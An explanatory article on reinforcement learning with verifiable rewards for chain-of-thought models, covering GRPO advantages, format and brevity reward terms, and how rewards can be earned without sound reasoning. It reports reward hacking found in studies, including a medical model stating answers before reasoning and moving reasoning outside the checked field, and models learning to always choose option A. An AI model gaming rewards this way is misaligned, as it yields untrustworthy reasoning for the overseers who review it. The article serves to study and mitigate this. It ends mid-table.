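# How rewards for format, consistency and brevity in chain-of-thought reinforcement learning can be earned without sound reasoning

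## How chain-of-thought training scores a response

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes before its final answer. Researchers first elicited it by prompting, with a few worked examples or an instruction to think step by step, and developers now also train for it with reinforcement learning. The model writes many responses to a question, a scoring rule assigns each one a number called the reward, and training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reward usually depends on whether the final answer is correct and readable. Some rules also reward brevity or agreement between the answer and the reasoning. A response can score well on all of these measures even if its reasoning is invalid, irrelevant or almost absent.

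### Checking the answer

In earlier training, the reward usually came from a reward model, a separate neural network trained on human preferences to predict which responses people like. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of openly released models, replaced that network with a small program on tasks where a program can check the answer, and introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The program returns a fixed reward (10 in that project) if the answer is correct and zero otherwise. On GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems, it extracts the last number in the response and compares it with the reference answer, so the text before that number doesn't affect the score.

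An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that such rewards need questions with known answers, and that feedback given only at the end is too sparse to refine the steps before it.

The common pairing of an accuracy reward with a format reward goes back to DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes an earlier version, R1-Zero, which the company trained without human-written solutions to imitate. The prompt told the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The reward gave equal weight to getting the answer right and to putting the reasoning inside its tags. An answer was right if it matched the reference in mathematics or passed a set of test cases in programming.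 DeepSeek trained the model "without imposing constraints on the reasoning process itself" because its researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could find.

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and its responses grew much longer although the reward had no term for length. Answers on that examination are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing explains almost none of the rise. But accuracy measures only whether the final answers are correct, so it doesn't show how many of them were reached by sound reasoning.

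### Comparing responses within a group

DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization (GRPO) to update the model based on its rewards. DeepSeekMath, an earlier paper from the company, introduced the method, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Older algorithms train an additional network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO instead samples several responses to the same question and uses their average reward as the expected reward.

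R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 responses per question. That is more than five million responses, far too many for people to read, which is a large part of the appeal of scoring them with a program.

Each response $i$ in a group receives an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of the response, $\bar{r}$ is the mean reward of the $G$ responses in the group, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, which measures how far the rewards spread around their mean. A positive advantage makes the response more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Training also keeps the model from changing too fast by capping the size of each update and penalizing drift from a reference copy of the model.

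Take eight responses, three of them correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 3/8, or 0.375. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{3 \times 5}/8$, about 0.484. Each correct response therefore gets (1 − 0.375)/0.484, about +1.29, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484, about −0.77. (Some software uses the sample standard deviation, which shrinks both numbers by about 6% and changes nothing else.)

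Suppose that two of the three correct responses contain a full derivation and the third is a guess. The guess also gets +1.29, because none of the formula's inputs reflect this difference. The update also applies the same advantage to every token (a word or word fragment) in a response, so a bad argument that happens to precede a correct answer becomes more likely along with the answer.

The size of a response's advantage depends on how rare correct responses are in its group. The algebra in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) implies that when $k$ of $G$ responses are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ and each wrong one gets $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$. If only one response in eight is correct, it gets $\sqrt{7}$, about +2.65, which is roughly twice what it would get if three were correct.

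Developers want a strong push if that lone success is the model's first real solution to a hard problem, but a fluke gets the same push. Dr. GRPO, a proposed variant of the method, drops the division by the standard deviation. The lone success then gets 0.875, and each success in the group with three gets 0.625, a much smaller difference. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the drawback is less weight on hard questions where a few correct answers may carry valuable information.

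When all eight responses are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. Bay and Yearick put the share of such groups at 44% on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates. The share will vary with the model and the questions.

### Four responses to one question

Reasoning is sound when its steps are valid and support the answer given. The second condition is needed because a model can reason validly to one conclusion and report another. Liu and colleagues similarly require a reasoning trace to be coherent and logically valid throughout. Soundness here describes only the written text, because a reader cannot check any computation the model may have left out.

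Consider a question with four options, A to D, of which C is correct, and a group of four responses to it.

| Response | Written reasoning | Tokens | Answer | Outcome reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Derives C by valid steps | 600 | C | 1 | +0.58 |
| 2 | States only that C fits best | 12 | C | 1 | +0.58 |
| 3 | Argues for B | 300 | C | 1 | +0.58 |
| 4 | Derives C by valid steps | 600 | B | 0 | −1.73 |

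Only Response 1 is sound, but Responses 2 and 3 earn the same reward. Both are false positives, meaning that the final answer is correct but the reasoning is unsound. Response 2 is also a lucky guess, which is an answer reached by chance, elimination or recall, without a derivation. Responses 3 and 4 are non-sequiturs because their answers do not follow from their reasoning.

The zero for Response 4 is defensible, since anyone who relied on that response would choose the wrong option. The effect on its text is harder to defend, because the update makes the 600 tokens of valid derivation less likely along with the one wrong letter. It does so with three times the force it applies to any other response.

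The outcome reward does not distinguish between the first three responses in this group. Over thousands of groups, training could still favour valid derivations, because they presumably lead to C more often than guesses do. How much it favours them is partly a mathematical question and partly an empirical one.

### The terms that developers add

Developers often want more from a response than a correct answer, and they put the extra wishes into the reward as extra terms. A general form is a weighted sum:

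$$R = w_{\text{ans}}\, r_{\text{ans}} + w_{\text{fmt}}\, r_{\text{fmt}} + w_{\text{con}}\, r_{\text{con}} + w_{\text{len}}\, r_{\text{len}}$$

The four scores measure answer correctness, format, consistency and conciseness, and the developer chooses each weight $w$. Projects use some of these terms and add their own. *DSPO* (2026), on reasoning about emotions, sums four weighted terms, including accuracy and format. Its accuracy term is 1 when the option the model chose matches the labelled emotion. *Gazal-R1* (2025), on a medical model, combines accuracy, format and length with a penalty for repeated phrases, so that the model cannot earn the length reward by padding.

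Answer correctness is the main term nearly everywhere, for the plain reason that users want correct answers.

The format term helps a program find the answer, which it must do before it can score it. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, marking off the reasoning also makes it easier to interpret and analyse. The format check can be very superficial. In the teaching code in Bista's *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), part of the format reward depends on whether the response contains the word "Step" or "Therefore". Models also learn to earn the format reward quickly. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the model, describes one project in which the format reward reached its maximum within about 60 training steps. The survey found no rigorous experiment showing that the term helps. Once every response in a group earns the format reward, the reward raises each score and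 the group mean by the same amount, so it cancels out of the advantage.

A consistency term is meant for cases like 3 and 4, in which the reasoning supports one option but the answer gives another. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues, describes the general problem that rewarding checkable answers while ignoring the steps encourages models to guess or make up reasoning. Some rewards with the same name don't test whether the answer follows from the reasoning. The "language consistency" reward in *DeepSeek-R1* is the share of words in the chain of thought that belong to the target language, and *LenGuard-GPC* (2026), on spatial reasoning, compares the model's behaviour under two versions of the prompt.

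The conciseness term rewards shorter responses because long ones take more computing time. DeepSeek's researchers listed needlessly long reasoning on simple questions among their model's limitations. Designs differ on which responses can earn the bonus. In *Think Right* (2025), only a response with a correct final answer can earn it, so the total reward is no longer a plain sum of the terms. *Gazal-R1* rewards brevity when the answer is correct and longer reasoning when it is wrong.

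Bista warns that a model can learn perfect formatting around wrong reasoning and advises that correctness should dominate the cosmetic terms. A large weight on correctness achieves this in a group with both correct and wrong answers, but not in a group where every answer is wrong. Suppose all eight answers are wrong and three of the responses earn a bonus of 0.1 for having the required format. The mean reward is 0.0375 and the standard deviation is 0.0484, so those three responses each get an advantage of +1.29, the same as a correct answer got in the earlier example. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the small weight on format. Without that division, the advantage would be about +0.06.

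The same arithmetic applies to a consistency or conciseness bonus, and also when all eight answers are correct. Because in many groups all the answers are correct or all are wrong, the minor reward terms may determine the direction of a good share of the updates, unless the developers discard those groups first.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the developers intended to encourage. Wang and colleagues express this mismatch as a gap, $\Delta = r^* - \tilde{r}$, where $\tilde{r}$ is the reward used in training (the proxy) and $r^*$ is the reward that would capture what the developers want. Suppose the developers value a correct answer with sound reasoning at 1 and everything else at 0. The gap is then 0 for Responses 1 and 4, and −1 for Responses 2 and 3, which each earn 1 point when they should earn 0.

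Formal definitions are stricter because they apply to a whole trained model. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines reward hacking as optimising a proxy reward in a way that leads to poor performance on the true reward. It calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward, and proves that, across all randomised policies, practically no two different rewards meet this condition unless one of them is constant. This shows that hacking is possible in principle but doesn't estimate how often it happens. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hacking as training on a proxy that leaves the true reward lower than it was for the starting model. By this standard, a model that guesses on some questions after training but solves many more soundly than before is not reward hacking, although many of its individual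 responses are.

Researchers disagree about whether models can hack verifiable rewards. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) claims that tying the reward to ground truth effectively eliminates the risk, because a model cannot trick a compiler or a formal proof checker. It concedes, however, that models will produce solutions that pass the check but fail to generalise. In the peer-reviewed version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues similarly treat hacking mainly as a danger of learned reward models and present fixed rules as the reliable alternative. Wang and colleagues hold that verifiable rewards also have a gap, because they leave the reasoning unchecked.

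A formal proof checker verifies every step of a derivation, so an invalid derivation fails. Most RLVR on mathematics and multiple-choice questions instead uses a program that checks only the final answer, such as an option letter, against an answer key.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what the developers intended. If they want only correct answers, Responses 2 and 3 are successes, and there is no gap between the reward and their goal. DeepSeek's decision to leave the reasoning unconstrained fits that view fairly well. But the company also cited interpretability as a reason for the format reward, and it used the larger model's reasoning patterns to improve smaller models. Both purposes depend on the text between the tags, so an argument for B that ends in C is a defect for them, even though the accuracy reward cannot detect it.

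## Format and answer-validity rewards

A format check compares a response with a fixed pattern. It can confirm that the required tags are present and in order, that a program can find an answer between them, and that the answer is a permitted one, such as a letter from A to E. The text in the reasoning field can pass without being reasoning. *Policy Optimization Prefers The Path of Least Resistance* (Sanyal, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) gives the strict pattern used in its experiments, which requires an opening reasoning tag, any run of characters, a closing tag, and then an answer field containing a boxed answer. The run can have zero characters, so an empty reasoning field would pass.

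Programs differ in how thoroughly they search for the answer. According to *Same Answer, New Box* (2026), the evaluation code for the Qwen2.5-Math models reads a letter from the text if the extraction function returns something other than a letter from A to E on a multiple-choice question.

The method used to find the answer in a response greatly affects which responses are credited. In a small open experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct wrote 500 responses to GSM8K problems, of which 140 ended in the correct answer. A program that accepted only tagged answers credited 44 of the 140. A program that took the last number in the text credited 128 but also wrongly accepted 5 incorrect answers. The most lenient program, which accepted the correct number anywhere in the response, credited 135 but wrongly accepted 57.

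A grader that counts only tagged answers can make better formatting look like better mathematics. In one training run that used this grader for the accuracy reward, measured accuracy rose from 0.100 to 0.270, while the share of responses with tags rose from 0.417 to 0.890. When accuracy was instead measured by the last number in each response, which doesn't depend on tags, it rose from about 0.265 to 0.282.

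### A medical reward with three outcomes

The best-documented case of a model working around a format check comes from *MED-RLVR* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The team trained Qwen2.5-3B, a base model with no prior training in following instructions, on 10,178 multiple-choice questions from medical licensing examinations. They adapted DeepSeek's prompt, which has separate fields for reasoning and answer, and gave the model no worked reasoning to imitate. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older alternative to GRPO.

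The reward function makes its tests in this order:

1. If the response lacks a valid format, return −1.
2. If the option letter in the answer field matches the reference letter, return 1.
3. Otherwise, return 0.

The first line gives format priority over correctness. A response that reasons soundly to the right option but omits a tag gets −1, less than a properly tagged wrong answer. Adding the tag would raise its reward by two points. Even when the answer is wrong, fixing the tags gains one point, the same as then correcting the answer, and the format is much easier to learn.

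The second line reads only the option letter and ignores the reasoning. The third line makes a well-formed guess safe, because it can't earn less than 0. A blind guess in the right format earns 0.2 on average, largely because there are only five options.

When Zhang and colleagues used reward functions that penalized wrong answers, accuracy was slightly lower and more responses stated the answer inside the reasoning field. Such a penalty might be expected to discourage guessing, but the reward gave no credit for declining to answer, so the model still had to pick a letter on questions it couldn't answer.

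### Six stages of behaviour

The way the model responded changed several times during ten passes through the questions. Zhang and colleagues divide the run into six stages and give a sample response for each, but they don't report how common each behaviour was.

| Stage | Typical response |
|---|---|
| 1. Format failure | Brief text without the required structure |
| 2. Verbose formatter | Correct tags around a wordy discussion |
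| 3. Concise structurer | Correct tags around a shorter discussion |
| 4. Direct answer hacker | The answer comes at the start of the reasoning field, which is now much shorter |
| 5. Step-by-step exploit | The reasoning comes before the reasoning field, which holds only the answer |
| 6. Reintegrated reasoning | The reasoning is back in its field and concise, with some hacking left |

The labels describe the text's position and length, and even the tidy third stage is poor evidence of sound reasoning. Its sample concerns a man with acute chest pain who needs a drug in addition to aspirin. The response dismisses four of the five options with the same phrase, "is not the best choice for this patient". It also recommends beta-blockers and then rejects propranolol, which it correctly describes as a beta-blocker, and the reward function could not detect this contradiction.

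In the fourth stage, the model began to state its answer immediately. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (Tarek and Beheshti, 2025) quotes a complete example about a patient with itchy, watery eyes. The reasoning field contains one sentence, which names ketotifen eye drops as the most appropriate treatment without giving any reasoning, and the answer field contains the letter B.

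Other responses from this stage open with a statement such as "The correct answer is C" and then explain it. A language model writes from left to right, so an explanation that comes after the answer cannot have helped to choose it, even if it is valid.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that listing the options in the prompt made this shortcut possible. Some sampled responses revealed a correct answer early, and training reinforced them. The team knew of no similar behaviour in mathematics or programming, where the prompt doesn't list candidate answers.

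They also tried penalizing early answers, but the model found other wordings that revealed the answer just as early. They suspect that a larger model, or one already trained on worked examples, would be less prone to this. Size alone may not be enough, since they saw similar patterns in Qwen2.5-7B.

In the fifth stage the model wrote out its reasoning again, but before the reasoning field instead of inside it. In the sample, about a woman with abdominal pain and nausea, the text before the field says that the model will go through the options step by step. The field contains only "Obstruction of the cystic duct". If such responses earned the reward, the format check must have allowed text before the first tag.

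This behaviour defeats the format requirement without necessarily harming the reasoning, because a derivation can be as sound outside its field as inside it. It does harm anyone who relies on the field, such as a reviewer who reads only the text inside the tags.

Still, the model learned some medicine, or at least learned to use what it knew. Zhang and colleagues compared it with a copy of the same base model fine-tuned on the questions and correct answer letters. The two performed about equally on 1,273 unseen questions from the same source. On 818 health questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder test that neither had trained on, the reinforcement-trained model scored about 8 points higher.

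The comparison somewhat favours reinforcement learning, because the fine-tuned copy had learned to output a letter without any reasoning. Some of the 8 points may come simply from writing something before answering. *Same Answer, New Box* examines how much of RLVR's gain outside the training domain comes from answer format. Format seems less of a concern here than in a comparison with an untrained model, since the fine-tuned copy had also practised giving an answer letter. Hacking can't easily explain the gain either, because announcing an answer early doesn't make it correct. More likely, one training run both improved the model's answers and taught it to evade the instructions about reasoning.

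### Rewarding format alone

In the medical experiment, the reward for correct letters limited how far the model could drift. The small GSM8K experiment removed that limit. It used GRPO with 100 training problems and eight responses to each. The prompt asked for step-by-step work with the final answer in tags. The table gives the values before and after training for three rewards. Accuracy is based on the last number in the response.

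| Reward | Share with correct format | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | 0.438 → 1.000 | 0.228 → 0.025 |
| Accuracy only, by the lenient program | 0.390 → 0.062 | 0.258 → 0.335 |
| Accuracy (weight 0.7) and format (weight 0.3) | 0.390 → 0.838 | 0.258 → 0.325 |

Under the format-only reward, most of the loss in accuracy came by step 20, when 96.8% of responses had the correct format and accuracy was down to 6.0%. Almost every response then earned the full reward, which left the model with almost nothing to learn from, and accuracy did not recover. Adding a reward for accuracy prevented the collapse. These are single runs of a very small model with small test sets, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but a fall in accuracy from 23% to under 3% is hard to attribute to noise in the test.

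Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found the opposite with a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They gave it a reward of 1 for any response with something inside a box, the usual marking for a final answer in mathematics, even if the content was wrong. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 13.8 points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and assigning rewards at random raised it by 21.4.

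Their explanation is that the format reward brought out a useful habit the model already had. Before training, 65% of its responses to MATH-500 contained Python code. No program ran the code; the model wrote it and then predicted its output. Responses with code were correct 60.9% of the time, and the rest at most 35% of the time. After 150 steps of training on the format reward, 466 of the 500 responses contained code, up from 325, and accuracy stood at 71.4%. (It had fallen back by step 300, where the 13.8-point figure was taken.)

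Two interventions support this account. Making the model open each response with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy to 64.4% without any training. When Shao and colleagues rewarded boxed answers only in responses that did not contain the word "python", the gain from training disappeared. The second result also counts against the simpler explanation that the reward merely taught the model to put its existing answers where the scoring program could find them, because the modified reward still required a box.

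The habit of writing code explains why the same reward often failed with other models. OLMo2-7B and the Llama instruction models in the study wrote no code before training, so the reward had no comparable strength to reinforce. OLMo2-7B-SFT, a fine-tuned version of OLMo2-7B, wrote code in 98% of its responses, but 21% of its responses with code were correct, compared with 40% of those without. The format reward lowered this model's accuracy, but accuracy rose by 8.9 points when the reward also required responses to contain no Python. A format reward can thus raise or lower accuracy, depending on which habits accompany the format. The collapse of the half-billion-parameter model is consistent with this, although nobody has identified the habit responsible.

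Some of the 13.8-point gain may also come from answers that the model remembered rather than derived. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B can reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, against 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B, which suggests that it had seen many of them before. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) hypothesizes that rewards unrelated to the quality of reasoning, including format-only rewards, push the Qwen2.5 models toward retrieving memorized answers.

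The results on newer problems fit that suspicion. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the format reward raised accuracy by 10.3 points, while rewarding correct answers raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 examination, written after the models' training data ended, the rewards that ignored the true answers produced changes of −0.4 to +4.5 points. But recall cannot be the whole explanation, because Shao and colleagues report that the model still answered correctly after they changed the numbers in familiar problems. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open, partly because the studies behind the rival explanations used different prompts, models and training settings.

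### Making the format harder to exploit

The most basic fix is to require a reasoning field. Sanyal and colleagues tested this on six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, comparing a reward that required reasoning followed by an answer with a flexible one that also allowed an answer alone. Under the flexible reward, every run ended with a model that gave answers without reasoning.

Dropping the reasoning usually lowered accuracy. The strict format gave the better result in 21 of 24 comparisons across four sets of tasks. On GSM8K, for example, Gemma-3 12B scored 94.6% with the strict format and 86.4% with the flexible one. The requirement is evidently useful, even though an empty field would satisfy it. Presumably the models rarely produced an empty field to begin with, and training cannot reinforce a response that the model never samples.

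A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model also prevented the shortcut. The model learned to skip its reasoning with a penalty coefficient of 0.1 but not with 0.3, though it earned less reward at 0.3. Such a penalty favours the model's behaviour before training, whether or not that behaviour was sound, and it slows useful changes as well as harmful ones.

#### Penalties for early answers and misplaced reasoning

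Tarek and Beheshti designed two penalties for the behaviours seen in the medical experiment. Their total reward is:

$$R = 1.0\,R_{\text{binary}} - 0.5\,P_{\text{answer}} - 0.3\,P_{\text{structure}}$$

The first term is 1 for a correct answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. The published formula does not specify a value for a correct answer in the wrong format, the case where the goals of correctness and proper formatting conflict.

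The penalty $P_{\text{answer}}$ targets answers given without reasoning. A language-processing network converts the whole reasoning field and stock phrases such as "the correct answer is" into lists of numbers that represent their meanings. If the field is similar enough to any of these phrases, the penalty equals the similarity score, which is at most 1. $P_{\text{structure}}$ is a fixed penalty for having too many words before the reasoning field.

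Under these weights, early answers still earn a reward. A response that announces the correct option in one sentence and has a similarity score of 0.8 would earn 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, while a careful derivation that ends in the wrong option would earn 0. Even with the maximum similarity of 1, the bare announcement would earn 0.5.

The similarity test also has an obvious gap. It compares the entire field with a short phrase, so a paragraph of medical detail after the announcement will probably dilute the match and bring the score below the threshold. The structural penalty counts words, so a short preamble passes, and it ignores what the field itself contains.

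The penalties clearly reduced the behaviours they targeted in one of the two models. Tarek and Beheshti trained on 1,000 questions and tested on 200 similar questions and 200 health questions from an outside source. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the share of responses with either violation fell from 23% to 5% on the similar questions and from 45% to 20% on the outside ones, compared with training without the penalties. For Llama 3.2-3B, it fell from 11% to 6% on the similar questions but rose from 32% to 36% on the outside ones, where accuracy also fell from 20% to 15%. With 200 questions in each test set, the changes for Llama could be due to chance.

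These violation rates come from the same detectors that supplied the penalties, so a model that learned to evade the detectors would show the same improvement as one that stopped committing violations. In a separate comparison at several thresholds, about 13% of responses without the penalties had structural violations, and at most 1% had early answers. The results therefore provide little evidence that the similarity penalty solves the problem that Zhang and colleagues could not.

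Independent ratings are inconclusive. Two judge models barely agreed on the quality of the reasoning, with a correlation of 0.055 between their scores. Human raters preferred the trained Llama model's responses to the original model's, but that comparison doesn't separate the effect of the penalties from that of the other training.

#### A minimum length

A length requirement is easier to apply. In *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve mathematics problems in ten languages, giving one point for a correct answer and one for the required format. The format point required at least 100 characters in the reasoning section, a rule they added to stop the model from writing minimal text and going straight to the answer.

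The rule would reject the 81-character sentence about ketotifen eye drops but accept it with "because they relieve itching" added at the end. A hundred characters is fewer than twenty words of typical English but much more text in Chinese, so the same threshold requires more content in Chinese than in English.

When Wu and colleagues removed the entire format reward, their models' outputs more often skipped steps, repeated themselves or included irrelevant text, especially with the smallest model and in languages with little training data. This supports using some format reward, but the test did not isolate the effect of the minimum-length rule. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their reward uses only final answers and the coarse structure of the reasoning. A minimum length also conflicts with any reward for brevity, and combining the two favors lengths just above the minimum.

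#### A bonus for keeping the format

Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, added a format bonus after their model began omitting its reasoning. One task was to find the longest increasing subsequence of a list, which is the longest selection of values that rises from left to right and can skip values. In the list 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, the answer is 335, 452, 606. The model had to report both the length, here 3, and the positions of the chosen values.

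When rewarded only for the correct length, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stopped writing out its reasoning after a few updates and gave terse answers. The researchers then changed the reward to 0.9 for the correct length plus 0.1 for the required format, which included a reasoning section. With this reward, responses stayed close to their original length.

With the bonus, the model again wrote longer text that looked like reasoning, but its answers did not depend on that text and its solutions did not improve. It often gave the correct length but remained weak at identifying the values that produced it. Nearly all its responses contained Python code, up from 35.1% before training, but the model did not work through the code to reach its answer.

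Alam and Rastogi also tried to predict the model's answers from simple properties of each list, such as its range and the length of its rising runs. A statistical model explained 87% of the variation in the answers after training with the format bonus, 74% after training without it and essentially none before training. They interpret this as a sign of shortcuts, but a model that solved the problem properly would also give predictable answers, because some of the properties approximate the correct length well. The failure to identify the right values is stronger evidence.

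A stricter answer check helped more than the format bonus. When the reward required the complete list of positions to match, the share of problems on which the model's most common list was correct rose from about 8% to 42%. A list of positions is much harder to guess than a length between 2 and 16. But this reward still does not depend on what the reasoning section contains.

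## Guessing when the possible answers are few

A correct answer is weak evidence of sound reasoning when the question permits only a few answers. On a multiple-choice or yes-or-no question, a model can reach the right answer by chance or by eliminating the others. Developers still use these questions, including in subjects such as medicine and law, because a program can mark them without interpreting free text.

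### How often unsound reasoning earns the reward

Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, split the probability of a reward into a part for sound reasoning and a part for flawed reasoning:

$$\Pr(\text{reward}) = \Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{sound})\Pr(\text{sound}) + \Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{flawed})\Pr(\text{flawed})$$

The second product is the share of all responses that are false positives. To estimate it, they treat the choice that follows flawed reasoning as a mixture of preference and blind guessing:

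$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{flawed}) = (1-\lambda)\,s + \frac{\lambda}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of options, $\lambda$ (between 0 and 1) is the weight of random guessing, and $s$ is the model's preference for the correct option despite its flawed reasoning. When $\lambda = 1$, the model guesses at random and is right once in $n$ attempts on average, while at $\lambda = 0$ its accuracy depends only on $s$.

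That preference can be strong because the options contain clues. *BenchMarker* (2026), which presents a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, gives the example of the options Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model that never sees the question could choose the soda can because it is the only drink. It could also infer that the question is probably about recycling, since the other three items don't degrade. The toolkit flags a question only if a model answers it correctly from the options alone and fails to infer what the question was, so the second route doesn't count as a flaw. An outcome reward would reinforce both routes because both lead to the correct answer.

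Guo and colleagues don't estimate $\lambda$ and $s$ separately, so the values here are illustrative. If $\lambda = 0.5$, $s = 0.6$ and there are four options, the chance of a correct pick after flawed reasoning is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5/4 = 0.425. If 70% of responses have flawed reasoning and sound reasoning always leads to the right option, then out of 1,000 responses, 300 earn the reward with sound reasoning and about 298 earn it with flawed reasoning. About half of the rewarded responses are therefore false positives.

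| Illustrative case | Chance of a correct pick after flawed reasoning | Unsound share of rewarded responses |
|---|---|---|
| Four options, s = 0.6 | 0.425 | 50% |
| Ten options, s = 0.6 | 0.350 | 45% |
| Four options, s = 0.2 | 0.225 | 34% |
| Ten options, s = 0.2 | 0.150 | 26% |

Lowering $s$ means writing wrong options that a model with faulty reasoning is likely to choose. In this example, that helps more than adding options, which shrinks only the guessing term and would leave the chance at 0.30 even if the number of options were unlimited. The ranking depends on $\lambda$, though. For a model that always guessed blindly, going from four options to ten would cut the chance from 0.25 to 0.10, and making the wrong options more tempting would have no effect.

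The formula also treats $n$ and $s$ as independent, but adding a tempting option changes both. This may be why the measured effect of adding options is larger than the example would predict. DeepSeek-V3.1 judged responses from Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and people then verified its judgments. The share of responses that combined a correct answer with flawed reasoning fell from 24.1% with two options to 9.5% with ten, a drop of about 60%. With the illustrative $\lambda$ and $s$, and a constant share of flawed reasoning, the drop would be 36%.

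### The number of options

Fewer false positives do not guarantee a better model at the end of training. Guo and colleagues took 9,417 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro and removed wrong options at random to make versions with two, four, six and eight options. They used GRPO to train a separate copy of each model on each of the five versions, including the original, then tested every copy on all five. The table gives the accuracy for the two-option and ten-option versions, and includes a larger model that they added as a check.

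| Model | Options in training | Two-option test | Ten-option test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 80.27% | 52.44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 76.98% | 58.61% |
| Qwen2-7B | 2 | 77.61% | 46.66% |
| Qwen2-7B | 10 | 68.68% | 50.07% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2 | 86.13% | 62.92% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10 | 83.79% | 67.94% |

Each model did better on the format it was trained on. Training Qwen2.5-14B on two-option questions raised its accuracy by more than four points on two-option questions but by only 0.3 points on ten-option questions. Averaged over all five tests, Qwen2-7B scored 58.86% after two-option training, barely below its best of 59.20% after four-option training. On the same average, Llama-3.1-8B scored 63.06% after two-option training, three points below its best of 66.06% after six-option training. Guo and colleagues conclude that the importance of the option count has been overestimated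 and that matching the training format to the test format matters more. That seems right for Qwen2-7B, but Llama's three-point loss is noticeable.

The mismatch comes partly from a learned preference for certain answer letters. When the correct answers to ten-option questions were spread evenly from A to J, models trained on two options still chose A and B too often, while those trained on ten options chose almost evenly. Training on a mixture of option counts is a reasonable default when the eventual format is unknown. It gave an average of 66.02% for Llama and 58.76% for Qwen2-7B, both close to the best result from training on a single option count.

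### A letter that always pays

A model can learn to choose a particular letter instead of reasoning. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned GSM8K problems into four-option questions and placed the correct answer at option A in all 1,266 training questions. Only correct answers were rewarded, but a model could earn every reward by choosing A without solving anything. In the formula, such a model has $\lambda = 0$ and $s = 1$, so flawed reasoning always earns the reward. They also trained other copies of the same models on the same questions with the options shuffled.

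The researchers then tested all the models on 135 new questions with shuffled options. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored about 67% after shuffled training and 26% after training on A alone, which led it to choose A 99% of the time. For Llama 3.1-8B, the scores were 82% and 31%. The larger Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, mostly kept solving the problems. Size alone doesn't predict which models take the shortcut, since the Llama model is larger than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which mostly didn't take it.

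Several models could still do the arithmetic. Mishra and colleagues counted the test responses in which the reasoning reached the correct number but the model chose a wrong option. For Qwen2.5-3B, the rate was 19% according to a program that compared the last number in the reasoning with the reference, and 66% according to a judge model. After shuffled training, the rates were 0% and 6%. The two measures differ widely, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but both rates were much lower with shuffled training. In one response, the model explicitly rejected option A and then chose it.

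The training procedure may have made the shortcut easier to learn. It began with questions that required only a letter, moved on to answers followed by reasoning, and put the reasoning first only in the last stage. By then the models had been choosing A without reasoning.

Another 200 training steps with shuffled options fixed only some of the models. On 50 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, two of the Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A about 84% of the time. Shuffling the options from the start takes little effort and prevents this problem, but it doesn't remove clues in the wording of the options.

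### Stronger wrong options

To study those clues, Guo and colleagues reduced each MMLU-Pro question to two options and varied which wrong option remained. A blind guess was right half the time in every version. They defined the strength of a wrong option as its share of a model's wrong answers. For example, if a model answers a question eight times and is wrong four times, choosing B in three of those four, then B has a strength of 0.75.

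| Wrong option kept for training | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 39.87% | 49.36% |
| Random | 46.66% | 52.44% |
| Strongest | 46.98% | 53.22% |

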